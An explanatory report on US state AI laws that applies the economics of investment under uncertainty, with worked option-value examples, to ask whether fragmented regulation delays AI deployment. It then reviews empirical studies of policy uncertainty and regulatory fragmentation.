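# Does fragmented AI regulation slow deployment, and does slower deployment make AI safer?

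## What counts as fragmented regulation and as slower deployment

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the body of law on how organisations build, sell and use AI systems. The European Union (EU) has one AI statute, the AI Act. The United States has no general federal AI law, so the states have written their own rules on chatbots, faked images, hiring software and the most capable models. Companies that sell in many states call these rules a patchwork and complain that they delay useful products. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI agree that the rules cause delay and welcome it.

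Those positions rest on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that firms facing divided rules release or adopt AI later than they would under a single rule. The second is that later release or adoption leaves people safer. Either could be true without the other. Fragmented rules might raise legal bills without delaying any launch. A six-month delay might give testers time to find a fault, or it might only postpone the harm by six months while patients or customers go without a helpful tool. Anyone who defends fragmented rules as a safety measure needs both claims, while a critic who blames them for lost growth needs the first claim and some reason to think the lost uses were worth having.

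### Strict rules, differing rules and rules in doubt

People use the word "patchwork" for several complaints about regulation. Strictness is how much a rule requires, whether or not it conflicts with other rules. Fragmentation means that several authorities regulate the same thing with rules that overlap or conflict. Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what the rule will be, when it will apply or whether anyone will enforce it.

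The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, comes close to pure strictness. It obliges websites to remove such images on notice, and it applies across the whole country. The removal duty began on May 19, 2026, a date that appears in the list of coming deadlines in the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*, a survey by a nonprofit that follows technology law. A site may find the duty expensive, but it knows what to do and by when. (Texas has a removal law of its own with a 72-hour limit, so even this field is not perfectly uniform.)

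State rules on hiring software are fragmented but fairly clear. California's privacy regulations require a business to assess the risks before it uses such software to choose between applicants. Connecticut requires only that employers tell applicants about the software and the personal data it uses, according to *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026), a bulletin from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. An employer with offices in both states can run two procedures, or carry out the Californian assessment everywhere and add Connecticut's notice, because obeying one state's rules does not mean breaking the other's. In cases like this, a company can escape much of the fragmentation by meeting the strictest state's standard nationwide. The remaining burden is mostly the strictness of that standard and the work of finding out what each state requires.

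Companies can face uncertainty even when the rules are short and come from a single authority. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a five-year moratorium on children's toys that contain AI, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026). That left toy makers in the state unable to tell whether the next year's products would be legal. Colorado created similar uncertainty for employers when it replaced its 2024 AI law weeks before the law was due to take effect. Courts can also create uncertainty after a law has passed, as when federal judges blocked California and Hawaii laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's image or voice.

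Industry statements tend to treat strict rules, inconsistent rules and legal uncertainty as one problem. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, published a survey of state AI laws on December 1, 2026. Its announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), cites "expansive liability provisions", definitions that vary between states, and legal uncertainty, and treats the inconsistency as the cause of the uncertainty. Inconsistency can cause uncertainty, but the Connecticut employer shows that it doesn't have to. The EU shows that uncertainty can also arise under a single law. It has one AI Act, yet in April 2026 a law firm's newsletter, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), raised the question of how a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus would change it. Startups' complaint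 is more specifically about fragmentation. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues that their central problem is the lack of consistency across rules, not any single rule.

The distinction matters because fixing one complaint may leave the others alone or make them worse. Replacing fifty state statutes with one national statute would end fragmentation, but the national statute could be stricter or looser than the state laws, and firms would have to guess which while Congress debated it. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, observes that President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws has added uncertainty. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. A moratorium, a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set period, is a form of preemption that may put no federal rules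 in their place.

### Development, deployment and adoption

Development is the building and training of an AI model, including its use inside the company that made it. Deployment is making an AI system available for real use, whether by its maker or by another firm that builds it into a product or a decision. Adoption is the decision of a firm, public body or person to start using an AI system, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through the economy over time. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that in state laws, a "developer" builds AI systems and a "deployer" uses one as part of its business. A hospital that buys AI scheduling software and uses it for its patients is therefore a deployer under these laws, though this report calls its decision to buy the software adoption.

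"Slower deployment" can mean that a maker launches late, that it launches in some states but not others, or that buyers hold off on a product already on sale. These delays show up in different data and may affect safety differently. For example, a laboratory that holds back a finished model can keep using it internally and training its successor. A launch can also be late for reasons other than fragmented regulation. Brennen notes that the Trump administration, a single national government, has recently restricted or delayed releases of leading models on national-security grounds.

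State laws apply at different points along this path. Those on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, apply to developers. Legislators usually define such models by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Third Way. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents. They must also give the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent include biological attacks, power outages and large-scale hacking, according to ABC News' *Trump tried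 to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Illinois followed the same pattern in 2026 and added yearly audits by outside firms, which begin in 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus among these laws around published safety frameworks, so the field most debated nationally is also one of the less fragmented. OpenAI first opposed the Illinois bill but later endorsed it as a step towards a de facto national standard. A shop or bank that buys access to a frontier model has no obligations under these laws, which could slow its use of AI only if a developer postponed a release in order to comply.

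Rules on automated decisions apply much closer to the point of adoption. California's regulations cover software that a business uses for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The business must assess the risks, tell people in advance and let them opt out, and its supplier must provide the facts it needs for the assessment. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports that most other governments regulating automated decisions require only disclosure. Passing a rule may not change what businesses do. New York City was the first American jurisdiction to regulate hiring software, and it forbids employers to use such software without an independent bias audit from the past year, but few employers have complied.

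Chatbot laws apply to whoever operates the chatbot, so they can affect deployment. Most concern companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Twelve states had such laws by mid-2026, according to MultiState. The laws commonly require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine, have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and protect minors from sexual content. They differ on age checks and parental supervision, where Republican-backed bills tend to require more. California has gone furthest in regulating when a chatbot can be released. From July 1, 2027, an operator must complete a child-safety risk assessment before offering a new or substantially modified companion chatbot in the state. A few laws ban a product entirely. California bans toys with companion chatbots from 2027 until 2031, and Minnesota has banned online services from offering tools that turn ordinary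 photographs into nude images.

Deepfake laws are the largest group of state AI laws, making up 67 of the 144 that MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted for 2025. They mostly punish the person who makes or spreads the fake, and they rarely matter to a company deciding whether to use AI. Thirty-one states now regulate political deepfakes. Some allow them with a disclaimer and others prohibit them, so the same campaign video can be lawful in one state and unlawful in another.

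The EU AI Act is a single law covering much of what American states divide among these groups. It applies to developers of models above the computation threshold, and it requires providers, users, importers and distributors of AI systems to ensure that their staff understand AI.

### The count in late 2026

There is no official register of state AI laws, and trackers' counts differ because they define an AI law differently. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports one state law in 2016 and over 131 by 2024. Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, counts 159 more in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026, across 29 states. These figures add up to about 400 by July 2026, but the sum mixes two definitions, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. California's governor signed more in September. Orrick's tracker, which includes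 only laws that may affect a business, listed just over 160 in January 2026.

MultiState found that only 28 of the 144 laws of 2025 put a duty on private companies. Its more detailed analysis in November, when the total was 136 laws and 26 had private-sector duties, identified one broad law on deployers and 15 narrow ones. Five of the narrow laws concerned health care and three concerned chatbots. The rest dealt with sexual deepfakes, pricing algorithms, schools, utilities and food delivery. The Future of Privacy Forum, using a tighter definition, lists 27 laws in 14 states from 2023 to 2025 that directly or indirectly affect private developers or deployers.

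A large retailer with stores in every state is a reasonable example of a typical deployer. The table lists the main AI-specific rules that would apply to its ordinary uses of AI, drawn from the inventories of MultiState and Bloomberg Government and from Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* as of October 2026.

| Use of AI | Where | What the retailer must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Maine | Disclose the chatbot if customers could take it for a human | In force |
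| Answering customers | California (revenue above $500 million) | Disclose the chatbot and offer a human agent | January 2027 |
| Screening applicants | New York City | Have an independent bias audit done every year, give notice | In force |
| Screening applicants | Illinois | Give notice | In force |
| Screening applicants | California | Assess risks, give notice, allow opt-out | January 2027 |
| Screening applicants | Colorado | Give notice and explain rejections | January 2027 |
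| Screening applicants | Alabama | Allow opt-out from wholly automated decisions | May 2027 |
| Screening applicants | Connecticut | Give notice | October 2027 |
| Setting prices | Maryland | Stop using shoppers' personal data to raise prices | In force |
| Advertising | California | Label synthetic performers | January 2027 |

The list is not exhaustive. For example, it leaves out the rules on hiring software from California's civil-rights agency. It includes about ten measures in eight jurisdictions, and only four of the measures applied at the start of December 2026. A retailer that uses AI only to draft text, write code or forecast stock is subject to none of them. A health insurer or the operator of a companion chatbot would be subject to many more. *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), by Epstein Becker Green, a law firm with many health-care clients, points out that a business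 can fall under three separate regimes in a single state if it uses AI for hiring, patient messages and coverage decisions.

The public argument usually starts from a much larger number, the count of bills introduced. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of states going in "fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) responded with MultiState's November figures of 136 laws enacted and 26 that regulated AI companies directly. Engine puts the 2026 total above 1,500 bills. Bill counts overstate the patchwork mainly because most bills die. About 12 percent of the 2025 bills became law. The counts also include many bills that have little to do with regulating companies. MultiState's tracker includes study committees, budget items for AI education and "right to compute" bills meant to protect the use of AI.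 The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 1,033 AI bills in 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025), classed 10.5 percent of them as private-sector use. New York legislators often introduce the same measure in both chambers, so one proposal can be counted twice. Many bills also copy each other, as the chatbot laws do, which makes the rules more alike.

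Bills that never pass may still matter to a company, because a firm planning a product for 2028 has to guess which bills will become law. Fifteen hundred bills are therefore poor evidence of fragmentation and somewhat better evidence of uncertainty, though a firm can ignore most of them.

The dates in the table make the effects of these rules harder to measure. Much of the regulation that would bind an ordinary deployer takes effect in January 2027 or later, so data on AI use through 2026 can reflect firms' reactions to rules they expected, but very little of their experience under those rules.

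## What the theory of investment under uncertainty predicts

Decades before AI laws existed, economists worked out how expectations about the future affect investment, mainly with factories, power stations and oil wells in mind. Their theory explains why a firm might sensibly postpone a project that looks profitable. Under the same theory, firms have no reason to wait in many other cases, including some of the most common uses of AI.

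### Why waiting can be worth something

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that the standard investment test taught in business schools gives wrong answers when the cost is sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover it if it abandons the project, and the firm could make the same investment later. Under that test, managers add up what the project should earn, discount the later sums because money next year is worth less than money today, and subtract the cost. They go ahead if the result, the net present value, is above zero. But a firm that commits today gives up the chance to learn more first. The value of that chance is the option value of waiting, and Pindyck counts it as part of the project's cost.

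An older source for the idea is Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (published in a journal in 1983), which set out to explain why business investment swings so sharply between booms and slumps. It showed that when an event has unclear consequences, many firms can gain by waiting until the consequences are clear, so they hold back at the same time. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, developed the argument into a general account covering hiring and new products as well as equipment. The word "option" comes from finance, where a call option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now.

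Suppose an employer is considering custom software to screen job applicants. The software costs 100 and yields 20 in the first year. Within that year the state legislature will choose either a light rule, such as a duty to notify applicants, or a strict one with audits and opt-outs. The two are equally likely. From year one onwards the software is worth 130 under the light rule and 50 under the strict rule. The employer discounts next year's money by 10 percent.

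Invest now: −100 + 20 + (½ × 130 + ½ × 50) ÷ 1.1 = 1.8

Wait a year: ½ × (130 − 100) ÷ 1.1 = 13.6

Investing now has a positive net present value, but waiting is worth 11.8 more. An employer that waits buys the software a year later if the light rule arrives and spends nothing if the strict rule arrives.

The effect also applies to projects that do much better than break even. In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, again with even odds. Building now has a net present value of $300, more than a third of the outlay, but waiting a year is worth $386. Although the factory's expected earnings are worth $1,100, the firm should build now only if construction costs less than $642. Pindyck adds that the uncertainty could come from government policy instead of prices.

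### Why only the bad outcome matters

Under Bernanke's rule, a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that investing now will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. If the employer waits a year, it loses the early gain of 20 but saves 9.1 in today's money by paying the 100 later, so delay costs 10.9. If it invests now, there is a one-half chance that it will have spent 100 on software worth 50, a loss of 45.5 in today's money. Delay therefore avoids an expected loss of 22.7 at a cost of 10.9, a net gain of 11.8, as before.

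The advantage of waiting does not depend on the software being worth 130 under the light rule. If it were worth 200, investing now would yield 33.6 and waiting 45.5, and waiting would still be better by 11.8. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) explains why. The firm collects the profits that follow good news whether it invested early or waited, so they cancel out of the comparison, and the two policies differ only in what happens if the news is bad.

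Changing the bad outcome does alter the decision. The employer would invest now if the software were worth more than 76 under the strict rule, or if the chance of that rule fell below 24 percent. A legislature that wants to avoid delay therefore achieves more by ruling out the harshest version of a bill than by making the mildest version milder. Bernanke's result holds even for investors who enjoy risk, because waiting lets them avoid a loss.

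According to Maoz, a rule that reduces profits only above the level at which a firm would enter the market does not change that entry level. Several AI laws resemble this case because they exempt smaller companies. California's duty to offer customers a human agent, for instance, applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A startup would become subject to it only after reaching that revenue, so the duty gives it little reason to postpone its launch.

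The principle explains when a firm invests better than it explains whether the project is worth doing at all. If the light rule left the software worth only 100, the employer would never buy it. In *The Effect of Sunk Costs in Telecommunications Regulation*, Hausman describes a real rule of this kind. American regulators required local telephone companies to let competitors use their new services at cost, so a company could only recover its cost on a successful service and lost everything on a failed one. Hausman argues that such a rule discourages new services even if the company has no sunk costs.

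### Changing one thing at a time

Changing any one of several conditions can reverse the decision to wait. The table shows each change separately, with the rest of the example unchanged.

| Change to the example | Invest now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 13.6 | Wait |
| The firm can recover 80 percent of the outlay | 15.5 | 13.6 | Invest now |
| Rivals raise the first-year gain from 20 to 35 | 16.8 | 13.6 | Invest now |
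| A known rule fixes the later value at 90 | 1.8 | 0 | Invest now |
| The rule stays open for two years, with a gain of 20 in each | 12.6 | 12.4 | Invest now |

When the employer can recover most of its money, the strict rule does less damage, because the employer would sell the software or claim a refund for 80 instead of keeping something worth 50. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* shows more generally that the ability to sell off capacity later raises the incentive to invest now, while the ability to expand later lowers it. Few costs are wholly sunk or wholly recoverable. Pindyck points out that cars, trucks and computers lose much of their value on purchase, even though any industry can use them, and that hiring and training staff is partly irreversible.

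The figure of 35 represents an employer whose competitors are about to use similar software and hire the best applicants. The extra gain from starting early then outweighs the value of waiting to learn the rule.

If a known rule fixes the value at 90, the employer has the same average prospect as under the undecided legislature, but it learns nothing by waiting. It invests now for a gain of 1.8, because spending 100 next year on something worth 90 would lose money. Ishii and Yan, who tested the theory on American power plants in *Investment under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2004), make the same point about legislation. Waiting has no value to a firm that is certain a law will pass, or certain that it will not. Settling the law therefore speeds up some projects and ends others, since the employer would never invest at a settled value below 88.

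If the wait is two years, the employer gives up two years of gains before it learns anything, and investing now is slightly better. Bernanke claims more generally that uncertainty does not hold back investment if it will not be resolved soon. State legislatures return to AI every session, and a firm that expects the rules to keep changing for a decade has little to gain by waiting one year. A New York toy maker in the autumn of 2026 had more reason to wait, because the governor had to decide on the AI toy ban by the end of the year.

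Firms may also catch up on delayed investment once uncertainty ends. *Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2013) models a firm that knows a tax will change but not by how much. The firm stops investing, then carries out the accumulated projects in a burst once it learns the rate. The burst is larger if the rate is low. If the decision is far off, the firm keeps investing for a while before it pauses.

### How high the hurdle can rise

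A single vote in a legislature settles the employer's problem, but many projects face fresh news every year. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), analysed a project whose value moves up and down unpredictably, much as a share price does. Pindyck sets out the solution. A firm should invest only when the project's value reaches V*, a multiple of its cost I:

V* = I × β ÷ (β − 1)

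β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate on safe assets, and σ is how much the project's value typically varies from year to year. The yearly cost of waiting, δ, is a fraction of the project's value and may represent income the firm forgoes or value it loses as competitors enter. If r and δ are both 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, β equals 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Raising σ to 30 percent increases that multiple to about 2.8. Keeping σ at 20 percent and raising δ to 8 percent lowers the multiple to about 1.4, because waiting costs more.

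Hausman applied the same method to local telephone networks and found a multiple of 3.2 to 3.4, which he applied only to the sunk part of the cost. The multiple was higher partly because telecommunications equipment gets cheaper every year, which is a further reason to wait. These numbers show that the hurdle can be high at ordinary levels of uncertainty, but they aren't estimates for AI laws, since a legislature changes a project's value in one jump rather than through small daily movements.

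### When uncertainty does not cause delay

A firm will delay a project only if it expects the opportunity to still be there later. Stokey's result depends on projects that belong to one firm, such as a retailer's site for a new shop. If several firms could take the same project, they would race for it and nobody would wait. Makers of general-purpose chatbots are close to this situation, since a user who adopts one company's product may not consider another's. A hospital that wants software fitted to its own records is more like Stokey's retailer, because no competitor can build that system first. On this reasoning, uncertain rules should delay adoption by users more than launches by makers.

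Competition alone does not remove the value of waiting, however. Maoz relates a 1993 result of John Leahy's that a firm facing free entry by competitors should enter at the same price as a firm that ignores their entry. Competitors' entry holds down profits in good times, but by the bad-news principle those lower profits do not affect when a firm should enter. Rivalry speeds up investment only if the early firm gains something that a late one cannot get, such as users who will not switch, or a reputation. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2023) adds that a power company may buy costly equipment early partly to convince its rivals that it will stay in the market.

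Long building times can also favour an early start. Suppose the employer's software takes a year to build, with 10 payable now and 90 on completion, by which time the legislature will have decided. If the strict rule arrives, the employer cancels and loses only 10. An employer that waits for the vote gets its software a year later, so the light-rule value now affects the choice between starting and waiting. With a light-rule value of 130, starting now yields 8.2 and waiting yields 12.0, so the employer still waits. At 250, starting now yields 62.7 and waiting yields 61.6, so the employer starts now. In the original example, no light-rule value, however large, could justify an early start.

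A firm can resolve some kinds of uncertainty only by investing. In separate work on projects of uncertain cost, Pindyck distinguishes uncertainty about how much time and effort a project will need, which a firm resolves by doing the work, from uncertainty about outside prices. Bernanke likewise notes that learning by doing can be a reason to invest. A company unsure whether an AI system can handle its customers' questions can find out through a small trial, but the trial won't reveal what the California or Colorado legislature will do. A firm that faces both kinds of uncertainty therefore has reason to run a pilot and postpone the full system.

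Firms may also invest early to influence the rule. Lawmakers may hesitate to ban a product that many voters already use, and a company with customers can show lawmakers evidence about how the product works. In the example, investing now becomes the better choice if buying the software early and then lobbying raises the chance of the light rule from 50 percent to more than about 66 percent. One employer is unlikely to have that much influence, but a company with millions of users might. Competitors who waited would benefit from the light rule too, which weakens the incentive to invest early. The wording of a law can also encourage early investment. California's child-safety assessment for companion chatbots, for example, gives operators a reason to launch or update before it takes effect in July 2027.

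If a firm cannot postpone its decision, uncertainty can raise or lower investment. Gowrisankaran and colleagues give the example of an oil company that must decide now whether to drill. A proposed environmental policy, with a 50 percent chance of adoption, would raise the oil price from $50 to $70 a barrel. If drilling costs $55 a barrel, the company drills while the policy is undecided, because the expected price is $60. If the government had settled the policy beforehand, the company would drill only if the policy were adopted, which is half the time. If drilling costs $65, the company does not drill under uncertainty but would drill half the time if the policy were already settled. Clarity about AI rules could likewise reduce the number of products launched, if companies are now launching in the hope that the rules will be mild.

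### Rules that are known but differ

Fragmentation affects investment differently when the rules are certain. If every state has published its rules and nobody expects them to change, a firm learns nothing by waiting, but it faces an extra cost for each jurisdiction. Ishii and Yan distinguish not investing because a project would lose money from delaying because investing later would be even better. Known differences between rules mostly lead firms not to invest. With a settled value of 90, the employer's project earns 1.8, so a compliance bill of 5 would lead it to drop the software rather than postpone it.

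Much of that cost is fixed, meaning it does not grow with the number of customers. A lawyer needs as long to read Maine's chatbot law for a company with a hundred customers there as for one with a hundred thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $100,000 a year on each state's rules and earns $5 a year from each customer. It needs 20,000 customers in a state to cover the cost. A new entrant that can win 1 percent of the population would lose money in any state with fewer than two million people, such as Maine or Montana. An established company with a 10 percent share could profitably serve even Wyoming. Fixed costs therefore deter small companies and leave small states with fewer products.

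Several features of current AI laws reduce this burden. The laws on frontier models apply mainly to the largest developers, and a state that copies another's chatbot law adds little new reading. A software vendor that produces the documents required in California can also give them to all its California customers, so that each employer doesn't have to start from scratch. This helps small employers more than small vendors, which have fewer customers to share the cost.

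A company can avoid some of the cost by following the strictest rule everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emissions standards, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide. This happens only if the strict jurisdiction's market is too valuable to leave, obeying its rule also satisfies the other jurisdictions, and running two versions of the product costs more than extending the strict standard to everyone.

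Whether the last condition holds depends on the AI rule. A risk assessment is a document, so a business that has written one for California can use it elsewhere at almost no extra cost. Providing a human agent for customers who dislike the chatbot costs money each time a customer asks for one, so a large retailer has good reason to offer this only to Californians. A manufacturer of AI toys banned in California will stop selling them there but continue in Texas and other states.

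The strictest-rule effect makes the effects of strict laws hard to measure. If a Californian rule delays a product's launch and the company applies the rule nationwide, the product arrives late in every state. A comparison of California with its neighbours would then find no difference, even though the rule delayed the launch in all of them. If the company withdraws from California instead, the same comparison may overstate the national effect.

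### What to expect for different uses of AI

The theory predicts that delay will vary across uses of AI and should be shortest for subscription software. A firm that pays monthly for a writing assistant can cancel when the law changes, and many such uses are not covered by any AI-specific rule. The firm would still lose some of what it spent on training staff and reorganising work. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, found that even small sunk costs can create a wide gap between the price at which a firm enters a market and the lower price at which it leaves. Firms may therefore be slow to adopt a tool even when cancellation fees are low, and a firm that has reorganised its work around a tool may keep it after a new rule makes it less attractive.

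Custom hiring systems are much better candidates for delay. A system built on one employer's records has almost no resale value, no rival can take the opportunity, and human recruiters can keep screening applicants in the meantime. The rules have also been uncertain, most obviously in Colorado. Bernanke suggests that firms could also respond by paying more for a flexible technology instead of committing to a cheaper, more rigid one. An employer might rent a standard product whose vendor must keep up with the law. Uncertain rules would then change which software employers use without reducing the number that use hiring software.

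Medical devices take a long time to develop and have large sunk costs, since a manufacturer cannot resell the results of a clinical trial if the device never reaches the market. Where approval or insurers' payment is in doubt, the theory predicts more delay than for office software, though the ability to stop between stages of testing reduces the delay. Because a federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration, approves these devices in the United States, uncertainty about federal policy should affect manufacturers more than differences between state AI laws, which mostly concern the hospitals and insurers that use the products.

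For fleets of self-driving vehicles, the sunk part of the investment includes the depots, the detailed maps, the local staff and the value lost when the company sells the cars. Under state-by-state regulation, the operator can recover part of its investment by moving the cars to another state if one state adopts a strict rule. A single national rule would remove the differences between states, but while Congress was debating it, the operator would face the risk of a bad result that it could not avoid by moving the cars within the country. Delay should therefore be longest where the company has to build most of its equipment on site.

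A developer that has finished training a frontier model cannot recover the training cost by holding the model back, so that cost should not affect the release date. Uncertain rules are more likely to delay the decision to train the next model, or the construction of data centres for it. They could still delay a release if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. The developer cannot take the weights back, so waiting to learn the rules on liability could be worth a great deal.

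Firms also have a reason to wait that has nothing to do with law. Bernanke raised the problem of a company deciding whether to buy a computer system now or wait for a better and cheaper one. A hospital choosing an AI system faces the same decision and may well postpone the purchase even when the rules are settled. Adoption data do not distinguish this kind of delay from delay caused by legal uncertainty. Researchers can separate the two by comparing similar uses of AI, some under unsettled rules and some under no AI rules, and by checking whether purchases jump when a legislature decides.

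## Statistical studies of policy uncertainty and divided rules

Economists have tested the theory's predictions on data from thousands of American companies. Some tested whether firms invest less when policy is uncertain, and others tested whether firms do worse when several authorities regulate the same subject. Nearly all the data predate AI laws and cover every kind of business, so the results describe how companies in general react. The closest parallel to state AI laws comes from two studies of how differing state medical privacy laws affected the spread of electronic health records.

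### Measuring uncertainty from newspapers

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, used newspaper articles to estimate how unsure companies are about policy, which nobody can observe directly. They searched ten large American newspapers, month by month from 1985, for articles that contained "uncertain" or "uncertainty", "economic" or "economy", and at least one of six policy terms: Congress, deficit, Federal Reserve, legislation, regulation and White House. They divided each newspaper's count by the number of articles it ran that month, adjusted the ten series to vary by similar amounts, averaged them, and scaled the result to average 100 over 1985 to 2009.

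To check the keyword search, the economists had students read 12,009 articles, using a 65-page manual, and judge whether each discussed uncertainty about economic policy. The quarterly correlation between the students' judgments and the computer's count was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The economists also used the readings to choose the six policy terms from about 32,000 combinations. Political drama alone does not raise the index. The federal government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 produced more than 8,000 articles, but fewer than 2 percent mentioned uncertainty, and the index showed no large spike.

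The index covers much more than regulation. Of the articles that met the criteria between 1985 and 2014, about 40 percent touched on taxes and about 17 percent on regulation. Three of the six policy terms name national institutions, and a dispute in the Colorado legislature affects the index only if one of the ten newspapers covers it as economic news. The index therefore mainly measures uncertainty about national policy, especially budgets and interest rates. It is a poor guide to how strict rules are or how they differ.

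Baker and colleagues compared companies that earn a lot of their revenue from government with companies that earn little. When the policy uncertainty index rose, the companies that depended more on government cut their investment rates and slowed their hiring relative to the others. The difference remained after they accounted for the stock market's expected volatility, which suggests that the cause was uncertainty about policy and not uncertainty in general. They also fitted a forecasting model to the whole economy, in which an unexpected rise in the index as large as the actual rise between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 preceded a fall of about 6 percent in investment and 0.35 percent in employment.

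They warn that these results do not prove that uncertainty caused the declines. Governments change policy in response to economic conditions, and often in anticipation of them, so bad economic news can cause both uncertainty and low investment.

### What happens to company investment

Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used the index to study investment by individual firms. Their version combined the newspaper count with the value of expiring tax provisions and disagreement among economic forecasters. They matched it to quarterly accounts from 10,278 American companies between 1987 and 2013, according to Szudejko (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*.

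When the index doubled, the average company's quarterly investment rate fell by about 8.7 percent. The index nearly tripled during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, and Gulen and Ion estimate that policy uncertainty accounted for up to a third of the 32 percent fall in investment. The effect grew for four or five quarters and lasted up to eight. Companies then invested more to make up for what they had put off, but the rebound took two to three years, as Gulen explains in Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The theory predicts such a rebound if firms postpone projects instead of cancelling them.

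Waiting should be most valuable for investments that firms cannot undo. Gulen and Ion found that investment fell significantly more among firms whose investment was harder to reverse, and also fell more among firms that relied on government spending. An ordinary recession would reduce investment at other firms too, so these differences are some evidence that firms were waiting for news about policy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies that own specialised factories and machinery also tend to suffer more than others in a recession.

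Because the index has the same value for every company in a given quarter, Gulen and Ion could not compare firms that faced uncertainty with similar firms that did not. Their estimate of the average effect depends on a few national episodes, the largest being the financial crisis. They tried to rule out other explanations by adding measures of general economic uncertainty, and the relationship remained. In *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, an editorial for the journal that published the study, Karolyi notes that election years do not explain the relationship either, since disputes over the debt ceiling and the budget also moved the index.

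*The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues, 2026) covers a single field of policy, which makes it closer to the AI case. It builds a newspaper index of climate policy uncertainty and isolates changes in the index that were plausibly unrelated to the state of the economy. When this uncertainty rose, firms more exposed to climate change cut investment and research more than less exposed firms did. The fall in research is relevant to AI developers because research spending is a sunk cost.

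Ceccarelli, Li and Lu (2026), in *Climate Investment Irreversibility*, found that American firms made more irreversible climate investments under President Biden than under President Trump. The increase was smaller for projects targeted by the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that subsidised clean energy. They attribute this to greater uncertainty about the subsidies. Generous subsidies should have made the increase larger for these projects, so the result suggests that uncertainty can weaken an incentive. However, the two administrations differed in many ways besides the stability of their climate policy.

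None of these estimates can be converted into a figure for the effect of AI laws. A doubling of the national index involves taxes, government spending and interest rates, while an undecided state bill on hiring software affects one type of product in one state. Baker and colleagues cite Shoag and Veuger (2015), who built separate uncertainty indexes for the American states and found that states with more uncertainty had much weaker economies. But a weak economy can also cause budget crises and political fights, so the direction of causation is unclear there too.

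### A score for divided federal oversight

*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) is the most direct test of fragmentation, which it defines as several federal agencies overseeing a single issue. It measures fragmentation using the text from 1994 to 2019 of the Federal Register, the daily publication of agencies' proposed rules, final rules and notices. Notices, which include hearings and enforcement actions, make up 44 percent of the words.

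Kalmenovitz and colleagues first used software that groups words which tend to occur together, and sorted the whole text into 100 topics, such as health insurance or endangered species. For each topic and year, they worked out what share of the words each agency had written. They then combined the shares into a score:

Topic score = 1 − the sum of each agency's share squared

The score is 0 if one agency writes everything on a topic. If one agency writes 75 percent and another writes 25 percent, the score is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375. The maximum is 0.992, when all 121 agencies write equal amounts. *Regulators and Gatekeepers*, a summary from the LeBow College of Business at Lowry's university, lists scores of about 0.38 for aviation safety inspection and about 0.95 for government procurement from small businesses.

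The economists then ran the same software on each company's annual report to measure how much of it covered each topic. A company's score is the average of the topic scores, weighted by those proportions. A maker of aircraft parts whose report is half about aviation safety inspection and half about small-business procurement would score 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.67. Banks tend to have high scores because several agencies oversee the few topics that matter to them. Medical companies deal with many topics but have low scores, because fewer agencies share each one.

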